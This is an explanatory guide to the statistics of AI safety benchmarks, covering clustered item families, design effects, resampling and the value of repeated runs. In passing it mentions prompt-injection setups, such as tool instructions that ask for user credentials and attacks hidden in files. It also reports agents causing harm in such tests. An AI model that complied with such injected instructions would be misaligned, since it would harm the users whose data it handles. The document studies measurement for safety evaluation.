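paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

That covers only the pairs a developer chose to report. A list of which items the model passed and failed would let anyone compare the model with any other that took the same test, including models released later. For a safety benchmark, the developer could identify items by number and leave out the harmful prompts and replies. Lin released the prediction for every question, along with code that recomputes every statistic in the paper.

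## What if the items come in families of similar prompts?

McNemar's test and all the standard errors so far assume that items are independent. Many safety benchmarks break this assumption because their writers build several items from one template, scenario or source text. Such a group is an item family, which statisticians call a cluster. A model that mishandles a request will often mishandle a reworded version of it, so the ten extra failures that put B behind A could all come from one weakness.

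### Where families come from

Writing a good test item takes much longer than rewording one. For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful tasks for AI agents, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. They made four items from each task by giving full or partial instructions, with or without a hint about which tool to use first, so the benchmark has 440 items in 110 families. The version in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) has 176 items from 44 tasks.

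Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) describe a version of SORRY-Bench that starts from 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics. They rewrote every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, ciphers and translations into languages such as French and Malayalam. This adds 8,800 items, so each original request belongs to a family of 21.

Templates can produce much larger families. *BBQ* (2021), a test of social bias, expands 325 templates into 58,492 questions, an average of 180 per template. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version for Bangladesh, keeps the same basic structure but makes only eight items from each template by combining two contexts (one that settles the answer and one that leaves it open), two questions (one negative and one not) and two orders for the answer options.

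*BioDisclose*, a biomedical safety benchmark by Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), has 480 prompts but only 24 scenarios. Each scenario has four kinds of framing, and each framing has five wordings.

Families of similar prompts are useful for finding out what affects a model. If a model refuses a request in English but complies with the same request in Malayalam, the language is probably the reason. Families cause a problem when someone calculates the margin of error on the overall pass rate as if every item were independent.

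### The design effect

The error a family adds depends on its size and on how similar the results within it are. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this similarity as the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between families. At r = 0, results from the same family are no more alike than results from different families, and at r = 1, a model passes either all the items in a family or none of them.

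Suppose r is 0.3 for model B, which fails 10% of items. If B fails one item, its chance of failing another from the same family is 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 37%.

To find the effect on the standard error, take n items in families of m. Each result has a variance of p(1 − p), and two results from the same family have a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The variance of the number of passes is the sum of the n variances and of the covariances for all ordered pairs of items. Pairs from different families contribute nothing. Each item has m − 1 relatives, which makes n(m − 1) pairs within families, so:

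variance of the number of passes = np(1 − p) + n(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p)

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the pass rate:

variance of the pass rate = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The second bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of this effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

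If the 500 items that B answered form 50 families of ten and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size is 500/3.7, or 135. B's standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.6 points, and its margin of error from 2.6 to 5.1 points.

More items from the same families would barely help. With 20 items per family instead of ten, the benchmark would have 1,000 items but an effective sample size of only 149. That size could never exceed 50/0.3, or 167, however large the families became. Doubling the number of families instead would double the effective sample size to 270. The unpaired comparison of two models with true pass rates of 90% and 92%, which took 3,200 independent items per model, would take almost 12,000 per model in families of ten at this correlation.

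The next table applies the formula to the four benchmarks. The correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 are assumptions.

| Benchmark | Items | Families | Effective sample size, r = 0.1 | Effective sample size, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 440 | 110 | 338 | 232 |
| SORRY-Bench with rewrites | 9,240 | 440 | 3,080 | 1,320 |
| BBQ | 58,492 | 325 | about 3,100 | about 1,070 |
| BioDisclose | 480 | 24 | 166 | 72 |

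At r = 0.3, BBQ's 58,492 questions give less precision than SORRY-Bench's 9,240 items, because they come from fewer families. The BBQ figures are somewhat too high, because BBQ's templates produce unequal numbers of questions and large families reduce precision disproportionately.

### The clustered standard error

An analyst who has the result for every item can calculate the error without assuming a value for r. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Write s for the score on an item, s̄ for the average score and SE for the ordinary standard error:

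clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same family. For B, a pass is 0.1 above the average and a failure is 0.9 below it. A pair of failures therefore adds 0.81, a pair of passes adds 0.01, and a mixed pair subtracts 0.09. If failures are scattered at random, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary standard error remains, but if they bunch together in families, the sum is positive.

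If B's 50 failures make up all the items in five families, the clustered standard error is 4.2 points, the same as for 50 independent items. If B instead fails exactly one item in each of the 50 families, the clustered standard error is zero. Zero can be reasonable if, for example, every family contains a Malayalam translation and B fails only those, because new families built the same way would probably give 90% again.

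The same method works for the gap between two models that answered the same items, with each item's score replaced by the difference between the two models' scores. In the earlier paired comparison, with its 20-to-10 split, the standard error of the two-point gap is still 1.1 points if each of the 30 discordant items belongs to a different family. It rises to 3.5 points if those items fill three families, two in A's favour and one in B's, because A then leads by only two templates to one.

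For a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is therefore the one between the two models' score differences on items in the same family, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) specifies. Two models may both score low on the same families and still differ by about the same amount on every family. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which gave four models the same 120 prompts, warns that applying the design effect for comparing prompts to a comparison of models would correct it in the wrong direction, because sharing prompts makes the comparison of models more precise.

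### How large is the correction in practice?

In 2024, Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM translates each math problem into ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered error to the ordinary one, and the table's last column gives a rough value of r calculated from it.

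| Test | Items | Families | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

MGSM is very close to the worked case for B, with families of ten and a correlation of about 0.3. But these are older results from reading and mathematics tests, and safety behaviour may follow a different pattern.

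BioDisclose gives a more direct indication, because Zhu and colleagues published intervals that account for the grouping of prompts into 24 scenarios. These intervals are 1.3 times as wide as those from the ordinary formula for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.8 times as wide for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three other models in between. They imply values of r from about 0.03 to 0.36. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed detailed technical information on 9.2% of prompts, with a published interval of 3.1% to 16.7%, while the ordinary formula would give 6.6% to 11.7%.

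All five models received the same prompts, so a benchmark doesn't have a single r for every model. With only 24 scenarios, each estimate of r is very uncertain, and some of the spread between models could be due to chance.

The correlation can be much higher when the variants are nearly interchangeable. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per rule, r averages 0.9. Accounting for that correlation raises the margin of error at a score of 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that the benchmark can't separate its top three models, which score within one point of each other.

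### Too few families

The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few families, because a small number of families gives a poor estimate of the variation between them. In simulations of small benchmarks with grouped items, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than they should.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem using one small model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each mathematics problem from a template. He repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and checked how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool. The first kind treated the problems as independent, and the second came from a bootstrap that resampled whole templates.

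| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampled templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the pool's score about half the time, although it was as wide as with 100. Resampling templates fixed most of this but not all. (Coverage exceeds 95% in the first row because the draws used up much of a limited pool, which reduces sampling error.)

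Rare weaknesses make the problem worse for safety tests. Suppose a model fails every item in 2% of possible families and passes everything else. A benchmark with 24 families has a 62% chance of including none of the families the model fails. In that case, the model gets a perfect score, and both the clustered standard error and the bootstrap give a margin of zero.

### Resampling and permuting whole families

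Zhu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling. They drew 24 scenarios at random from the original 24, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and kept all 20 prompts of each scenario together. They then calculated the failure rate for that sample. They repeated the whole process 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method preserves the dependence between prompts in the same scenario without requiring an estimate of r.

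To compare two models, they took the difference between the models' failure rates on each of the 24 scenarios and ran a permutation test, which applies the coin-toss reasoning of McNemar's test to these differences. The test randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the observed one. It needs at least six families to reach the 5% level, just as McNemar's exact test needs at least six discordant items.

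Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate was 12.5 points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If the 480 prompts were independent, an unpaired test would give z = 3.9, which is very strong evidence of a difference, but the permutation test gives p = 0.056. The bootstrap interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 24.0 points, which just excludes zero. Its disagreement with the permutation test is probably another sign that bootstrap intervals are slightly too narrow when there are few families. A standard small-sample correction for 24 families would widen the interval to about −0.2 to 25.2 points, which includes zero.

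### Modelling the families

In the beta-binomial model, each family has its own pass rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and the items are independent once that rate is fixed. The distribution's mean is the overall pass rate, and its spread determines r. For B, with families of ten and r = 0.3, the model predicts that about 64% of families will have no failures, compared with 35% if the items were independent.

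In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped items, a Bayesian version of this model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. As in their simpler simulations, the design of the simulations favours the Bayesian method. Its prior puts the correlation fairly high, typically around 0.5, and this strongly influences the results when there are few families.

The beta-binomial model is especially useful after a test with no failures. For 500 independent items, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.6%. Putting the effective sample size of 135 into the same formula gives 2.2%, but Kaur calls this a rough heuristic, because the design effect describes the variance of a score, not the chance of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial model with r = 0.3 gives a bound of 1.4%. If each family passed or failed as a whole, the bound would be 5.8%, because the test would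 amount to 50 trials. A test with no failures can't show which value of r is right, because there are no failures to check for clustering.

Multilevel models extend the idea to several layers, such as prompts within scenarios within risk areas. They estimate how much of the variation comes from each layer and pull the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a framework for fitting such models to AI evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared multilevel models with resampling by group. On an agent benchmark, the multilevel estimates of the benefit of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

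Another option is to take r from earlier results. Qiu estimated it from a separate set of 15 source questions and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage with ten templates rose to 93%, but it stayed at 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, so the correction doesn't work for every kind of score. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the public results of three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. Individual systems differed considerably, as the models on BioDisclose did, so a borrowed r should be checked when the new results arrive.

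### What counts as a family?

Items often belong to several groups at once. An AgentHarm item belongs to a task and to a harm category, and a SORRY-Bench item shares its topic with nine other base requests and their rewrites. To decide which groups count as families, it helps to imagine someone building a second benchmark of the same kind. The groups they would replace with new examples are families, while those they would keep, such as a fixed list of harm categories, are part of the design.

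By this test, AgentHarm has 110 families rather than one for each of its 11 categories. Treating the categories as families would count differences between fraud and harassment as sampling error, even though every version of the benchmark would cover both equally.

Qiu showed how easily groups of similar problems can be mistaken for families. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has no labelled sources, so he grouped the problems by subject and difficulty. When each test drew all its problems from only 12 of the 35 groups, the design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well, which could suggest that the groups were families. But when every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time and needed no widening.

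The distinction matters most for large groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, as families of about 859 questions each. At that size, a correlation of 0.001 between questions in the same family almost doubles the variance. The paper presents this as a sensitivity check, which is sensible because the larger variance would overstate the error for anyone interested in those 14 subjects alone.

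Within the part that would change, it is safer to group items at the highest level at which they share a source. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates, but they come from 100 original questions, each with up to three levels of difficulty. Qiu first split the templates into a pilot set and a test set, then found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test set at another difficulty level. Grouping by original question accounts for similarity both within a template and between templates from the same question, but it leaves fewer families.

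Prompts can also be grouped by the type of rewrite they share. A model that is weak in Malayalam, for example, may fail the Malayalam version of many unrelated SORRY-Bench requests. If the score is meant to describe only the benchmark's 20 types of rewrite, the choice of rewrites adds no sampling error. If they stand for all the ways users might phrase a request, they are a sample of only 20, and adding more requests would not reduce the error from that small sample.

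Some benchmarks don't label their families. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for families by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouping prompts whose embeddings were close. They measured how strongly the prompts clustered on a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered and values near 1 mean tightly grouped. The three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and one set of attacks from Garak, a security scanner, scored 0.88. In tests with four Garak sets and two small models, the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

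Similar meaning is an imperfect guide to similar results, because a model can treat two similar prompts differently. An embedding may also miss the link between a request and its translation or encrypted version. Llewellyn and colleagues checked their groups against human labels and got broadly similar scores from both.

Their method also changes the score, because it gives every group equal weight however many prompts it contains. On one attack set, a model's estimated rate fell from 31% to 26%. The interval narrowed as well, from 22–40% to 24–28%, although allowing for families would normally widen it. The narrower interval reflects uncertainty about the model's rate on the groups in the benchmark and leaves out how much the rate might differ on new groups.

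## Does the score describe these items or others like them, and what do repeated runs add?

Even unrelated benchmark items can differ in difficulty. A model may refuse a crude request for a bomb recipe every time and a subtler one only half the time. The binomial formula uses a single pass probability for all items. This gives the right standard error if the items are random draws from a larger pool, but it overstates how much the score would vary between runs on the same items.

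### A rerun on the same items

Write pᵢ for the model's chance of passing item i, and p for the average of these chances over all n items. One run of item i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding these variances and dividing by n², as before, gives the variance of the score:

variance on a fixed set = [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/n

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p minus the average of pᵢ². An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the average of pᵢ² is p² + V, where V is the variance of the item probabilities. Therefore:

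variance on a fixed set = [p(1 − p) − V]/n

If every item is equally hard, V is zero and the binomial formula is exact. Otherwise the formula gives too large an error for a rerun.

In the extreme case, model B always passes 450 of the 500 items and always fails the other 50. V is then 0.09, the same as p(1 − p), so the variance across reruns is zero and B would score exactly 90% every time. The binomial formula still gives a standard error of 1.3 points.

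A more realistic B might always pass 430 items, always fail 30 and have a 50% chance on each of the remaining 40. Its average is still 90%, but only the 40 uncertain items can change its score between runs. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is therefore 0.02, which leaves 0.07 for V. The standard error for a rerun is √(0.02/500), or 0.6 points, less than half the binomial figure. A second run on the same items would score within 2.6 points of the first about 99.7% of the time, compared with 83% for a run on 500 new items.

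Published counts from a safety benchmark fit the fixed-set formula well. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks with a built-in risk, such as a tool whose instructions ask for the user's credentials, and used programs to check whether harm occurred. It ran each task four times in each of several harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools) and scored a model only on tasks whose harmless version the model could reliably complete.

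Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19.1% of runs, over 769 combinations of task and harness. In 88% of the combinations, all four runs had the same outcome. The overall rate had a standard deviation of 0.64 points from one round of runs to the next. The binomial formula predicts 1.42 points, and the fixed-set formula, with V estimated from the published counts, predicts 0.65. Four rounds are too few to measure one model's variation precisely, but the pattern holds across all 11 models, with observed standard deviations averaging 0.76 points, compared with 0.74 from the fixed-set formula and 1.51 from the binomial one.

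### The fixed-benchmark rate and the population rate

The observed pass rate is the natural estimate of both the model's true average pass rate on exactly the items in the benchmark (the fixed-benchmark rate) and its true average on the wider set of items the benchmark is meant to represent (the population rate). Its margin of error depends on which of the two the reader wants to estimate.

A developer who reruns a test suite to see whether a model has become worse on those items after an update needs the fixed-benchmark rate. So does a regulator with a complete list of requests that a model must refuse. A claim that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, or that one model is safer than another, covers more than the items in the test, so it requires the population rate.

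*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST and also known as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The paper analyses the results of 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. NIST's summary of the paper, *New Report*, compares intervals from several methods for one of these benchmarks, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond. The usual standard error, based on the spread of the question scores, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy. As a result, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing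 significantly on the wider population.

This could be true of A and B. Suppose both have a 50% chance of passing each of the same 40 items. Of the other 460, B always passes 430 and always fails 30. A always passes the same 430 and 10 of the 30 that B fails, and always fails the other 20. On average, a single run of each model would give the results in the earlier paired example, with 20 items that only A passes and 10 that only B passes. On these 500 items, the standard error of the gap is √(0.02/500 + 0.02/500), or 0.9 points, and the 95% interval is 0.2 to 3.8 points. The paired interval for the wider population was −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the two-point lead is significant for these 500 items but not for others like them.

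With only one run per model, however, an analyst can't tell which items' results would change from run to run, and so can't calculate the narrower interval.

### Benchmark items are rarely a random sample

Estimating the population rate assumes that the items are a random sample of the population, but benchmark builders almost never sample at random. They write items, borrow them from older tests or generate them with a model, and then discard many of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, which found that 27% of the papers chose at least some of their items by convenience.

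Some benchmark builders select items because a model fails them. Feng and colleagues tried each task on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, aiming for tasks on which it caused harm. They revised those that missed this target and needed a documented reason to keep any that still fell short. The resulting failure rates describe tasks known to be risky for a small model, and coding work in general could be much safer. OpenAI's mental health tests have the same limitation because they were built around cases that its earlier models handled badly.

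Selecting items can change a score a lot without any change in the model. Suppose a developer keeps only the 50 items that B failed in one run. On average, 30 of these are items B always fails and 20 are items it has a 50% chance of passing. If B takes the test again, it will pass about 10 of the 50, or 20%. B's first score on these items was 0% because they were selected for its failures, and its rate on the original items is 90%, so the 20% is a poor guide to anything except those 50 items.

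*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) deliberately selects items near the limit of what a model can handle, where it passes about half the time. These items help locate that limit, but the raw pass rate on them will be close to 50% for safe and unsafe models alike. Results on these items also vary the most between reruns, because V is close to zero and p(1 − p) is at its maximum.

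A benchmark can also differ from real use in subject matter and style. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks. Kaur also makes the more general point that a model could pass every test prompt and still fail on a kind of request that is common in deployment but absent from the test. No calculation from the test results alone can rule that out.

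Even so, a population margin can be useful for estimating how much the score might have changed if the same people had built another benchmark in the same way. Chance plays some part in which requests they think of, and treating the items as a random sample gives a rough measure of its effect. The margin doesn't include any bias in their selection, so it is usually a minimum for claims about requests outside the benchmark. The fixed-benchmark margin requires no assumption about how the items were chosen, but it gives no information about other requests.

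### What more runs can and can't reduce

Running every item several times and averaging the results reduces the randomness in a model's replies. It doesn't change which items are in the test. Let W be the within-item variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and let V again be the variance between items. Together they add up to p(1 − p). With K runs per item, the variances of the score are:

for the fixed-benchmark rate: W/(nK)

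for the population rate: (V + W/K)/n

With one run per item, the second formula reduces to the binomial formula, p(1 − p)/n. As K grows, the error for the fixed-benchmark rate falls towards zero, but the error for the population rate never falls below √(V/n).

For B, with W = 0.02 and V = 0.07, the 95% margins of error in percentage points are:

| Runs per item | Fixed-benchmark rate | Population rate | All runs counted as separate items |
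|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 1.2 | ± 2.6 | ± 2.6 |
| 2 | ± 0.9 | ± 2.5 | ± 1.9 |
| 5 | ± 0.6 | ± 2.4 | ± 1.2 |
| 10 | ± 0.4 | ± 2.4 | ± 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 2.3 | 0 |

The last column shows the common mistake of putting all 2,500 results from five runs of 500 items into the binomial formula. The resulting margin of 1.2 points is about twice the correct margin for the fixed-benchmark rate and half the correct margin for the population rate. Runs of the same item resemble one another, as items in the same family do, and the intraclass correlation between runs here is 0.07/0.09, or 0.78.

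Adding new items reduces the error in estimating the pass rate for the wider population of items much faster than rerunning the same items. Running 1,000 items once takes as many runs as running 500 items twice, but it gives a margin of error of 1.9 points instead of 2.5.

The benefit of more runs depends on how many items the model passes on some runs and fails on others. In Miller's example, where the chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, W is 1/6 and V is 1/12. Compared with one run per item, two runs reduce the variance of the estimated population rate by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

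Two runs per item are enough to estimate W as half the share of items on which the runs disagree. B's two runs would disagree on about 20 of the 500 items, or 4%, so W is about 0.02. Subtracting this from p(1 − p) gives V. With more than two runs, each item's estimate is its observed pass rate times its observed failure rate, multiplied by K/(K − 1) to correct for the small number of runs.

Repeated runs can help much more when comparing two models on the same items, because pairing removes the variation in item difficulty that both models share. In the example above, A and B truly differ on only 10 items. The other 20 discordant results come from chance on the 40 uncertain items, and this chance variation averages out over many runs. With one run per item, the paired 95% interval for the gap in the population is −0.1 to 4.1 points. Five runs per item narrow it to 0.5 to 3.5, and unlimited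 runs would narrow it to 0.8 to 3.2. Unlimited runs would therefore reduce the interval's width by more than 40%, compared with only 12% for the margin on B's own score.

Developers might instead try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. Miller advises against this. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so in his example of a true-or-false test, every item becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Their total stays the same for a single run, and more runs can no longer reduce it. The change can also bias the score. If the chances of passing range evenly from one third to 1, the average score is 75% at temperature zero, but users who run the model at the normal temperature would get 67%.

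### Five runs of 99 coding problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran each problem five times with each of two versions of the prompt, for 15,840 runs in total. LeetCode's judge decided whether each program was correct.

For each model, they calculated a Wilson interval as if all 495 runs with one prompt were separate problems. For the median model, this interval was 2.05 times too narrow for the pass rate on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the pass rate on the fixed set. The median intraclass correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, close to B's 0.78.

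Unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. The gain is small because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. The counts that Feng and colleagues published for their safety tasks lead to similar figures. By the same calculation, the possible narrowing ranges from 7% to 26% across the 11 models, with a median of 14%. (This treats each combination of task and harness as a separate item, although combinations that share a task are related.)

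With intervals that allow for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate, including pairs in the top three, even though the comparisons were paired. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, were neighbours, but the data gave only a 57% probability that their order was correct. A test with 99 problems can miss fairly large differences, so the models in the unresolved pairs may well differ in ability.

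Whether to buy more runs or more problems depends on their prices. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that produces the smallest error for the population rate on a fixed budget:

best number of runs = √[(W/V) × (cost of a new item/cost of one run)]

If a new item costs 100 times as much as a run, the best B is about five. A safety task that needs its own simulated computer system and expert checks could easily cost that much more than a run. A short harmful prompt costs little more to write than to run, so a single run is best. Errors in the estimated price have little effect. On the coding test, five runs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best B would if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

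Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat a test like theirs is to estimate V and W, and that two or three runs are enough for this. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and problems that were mostly very easy or very hard for each model. More runs would help more at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty. They also took the most recent problems on the site instead of a random sample, and they call it an idealisation to treat their results as describing a wider population of problems.

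### Mixed models and their assumptions

Keller and colleagues show that a generalized linear mixed model can give narrower intervals for the population rate. In its simplest form, this statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a pass:

ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = ability − difficulty of item i

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of passing is 50%. If ability is three units higher, the chance is 95%, and if it is one unit lower, the chance is 27%. The method typically treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread. It can then calculate the average pass rate over the whole curve, including difficulties missing from the benchmark. Results from other models help estimate how hard each item is.

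The extra precision depends on assumptions. One is that the items' difficulties follow a bell curve, which may not be true, especially if the builder discarded all the easy items. The simplest form also assumes that if one item is harder than another for one AI model, the same is true for every model, which doesn't always hold for safety. Feng and colleagues found that 10 of their 11 models failed more often when the attack was hidden in files or other material than when it was in the user's request. The gap was large for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly reversed for Claude Opus 4.8. More complex mixed models can allow for such differences, but they need more data.

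The method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and it estimates V and W along with the score. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with questions about simple tables and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty, while the models were less consistent from run to run on the logic questions. More runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score. Estimated difficulties can also help find faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had chosen.

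None of this makes the items a random sample. A mixed model can extrapolate to more items of the same kind, but not to kinds of request missing from the benchmark.

### Intervals for the items at hand

Estimating the fixed-benchmark rate requires no assumptions about where the items came from. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses this fact to construct intervals that have at least their stated coverage for any number of items, any number of runs and any set of item pass probabilities. The method tests every possible distribution of pass probabilities over the items and rejects those that fit the observed counts badly. It calculates the error for each distribution from the variance that distribution implies, much as Wilson's interval does for a single rate.

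The same set of surviving distributions gives intervals for many quantities at once, such as the average pass rate or the share of items that the model passes at least half the time. The usual alternative is to treat each item's observed rate as its true rate and resample the items. In Ye's simulations, the intervals from this method contained the true value less often than stated in 41 of 135 settings.

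The guarantee makes the intervals wide. On real data with up to 128 runs per item, they were wider than those from an existing approximate method. When Ye extended his intervals to cover the population rate, they were about twice as wide as the approximate ones. For an average pass rate on a few hundred items, the simpler formula √(W/(nK)) is usually good enough. Ye's method is more useful for questions about the distribution of the item probabilities.

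Ye points out that repeated runs can give an informative lower limit on the share of problems a model can ever solve, but no useful upper limit, because a model that has failed a problem on every run so far may still have a small chance of solving it. By the same logic, testers can put a lower limit on the share of harmful requests that a model would ever help with, but they can't show that the share is small.

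### How often do safety verdicts change?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) measured how often verdicts on harmful requests change between runs. Larsen gave 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

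For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs on 92.5% of requests. A single run matched the majority of the five runs at its own temperature on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that single runs are not reliable enough and recommends at least three runs when results come from several temperatures.

The remaining 7.5% is an error rate for individual requests. The pass rate is much more stable, because some runs are worse than the majority verdict and others are better, and most of these errors cancel. If the model gives a minority verdict on 7.5% of requests, random variation in the replies contributes a standard error of at most about 0.9 points to its pass rate on 876 requests. That is less than the 1.3 points that the binomial formula gives at Llama's refusal rate of 83%.

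In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated runs at temperature zero changed 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts. The verdicts changed because the order in which a computer adds numbers can differ slightly between runs, and one changed word can alter the rest of a reply. The changes nearly cancelled out, but one of the paper's summary measures still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 across repeats.

In Larsen's data, the uncertain requests were concentrated in a few subjects. For Llama, 89% of the 112 requests he classed as copyright-related were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. The effect of extra runs therefore depends on a benchmark's mix of topics. All four models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the much larger models that companies now release.

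Some of the changes came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature zero, and the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of them. More runs would average out this noise, but not a judge's tendency to be too strict or too lenient. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) split the variance in ratings on AILuminate, another safety benchmark, and found that the largest share, 43.8%, came from the choice of judge. Rerunning the same items with the same judge leaves that part unchanged.

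### Average, majority or any failure?

Evaluators who repeat runs must also choose how to combine the results. A majority verdict, like the one Larsen uses as his reference, counts an item as passed if the model refuses in 11 runs out of 20 and helps in the other nine. This is a strange definition of safe for a harmful request, because each user receives a single reply. The average over all runs estimates how often a reply to these requests is harmful.

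If an attacker can try repeatedly, the share of items with at least one failure is more relevant. In the example, B fails 10% of the time on average, but in five runs it would fail at least once on 13.8% of the items. On the tasks from Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19.1% of single runs, and at least once in four runs on 25.4% of the combinations. Feng and colleagues use the second measure for their main results. Larsen calculated that an attacker would need a median of two attempts on requests where a model had complied at least once.

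The share of items that a model fails at least once rises with the number of runs per item, so two such shares are comparable only if they are based on the same number of runs. A model can look worse with twenty runs per item than with four, even if its behaviour is identical.

When a developer leaves out these details, its results can be misread. For Claude 2, released in 2023, Anthropic reported four harmful results on 328 test prompts. Gizmodo described them as four cases in which the model gave a harmful response. Kaur notes that Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the four is a count of prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

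The rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was, between four and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic said the model gave bad responses about half the time on one of the four prompts, but gave no count for the others. Feng and colleagues published how many combinations had harm in zero, one, two, three or all four runs, which is enough to calculate either rate.

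## When can two models be called equally safe?

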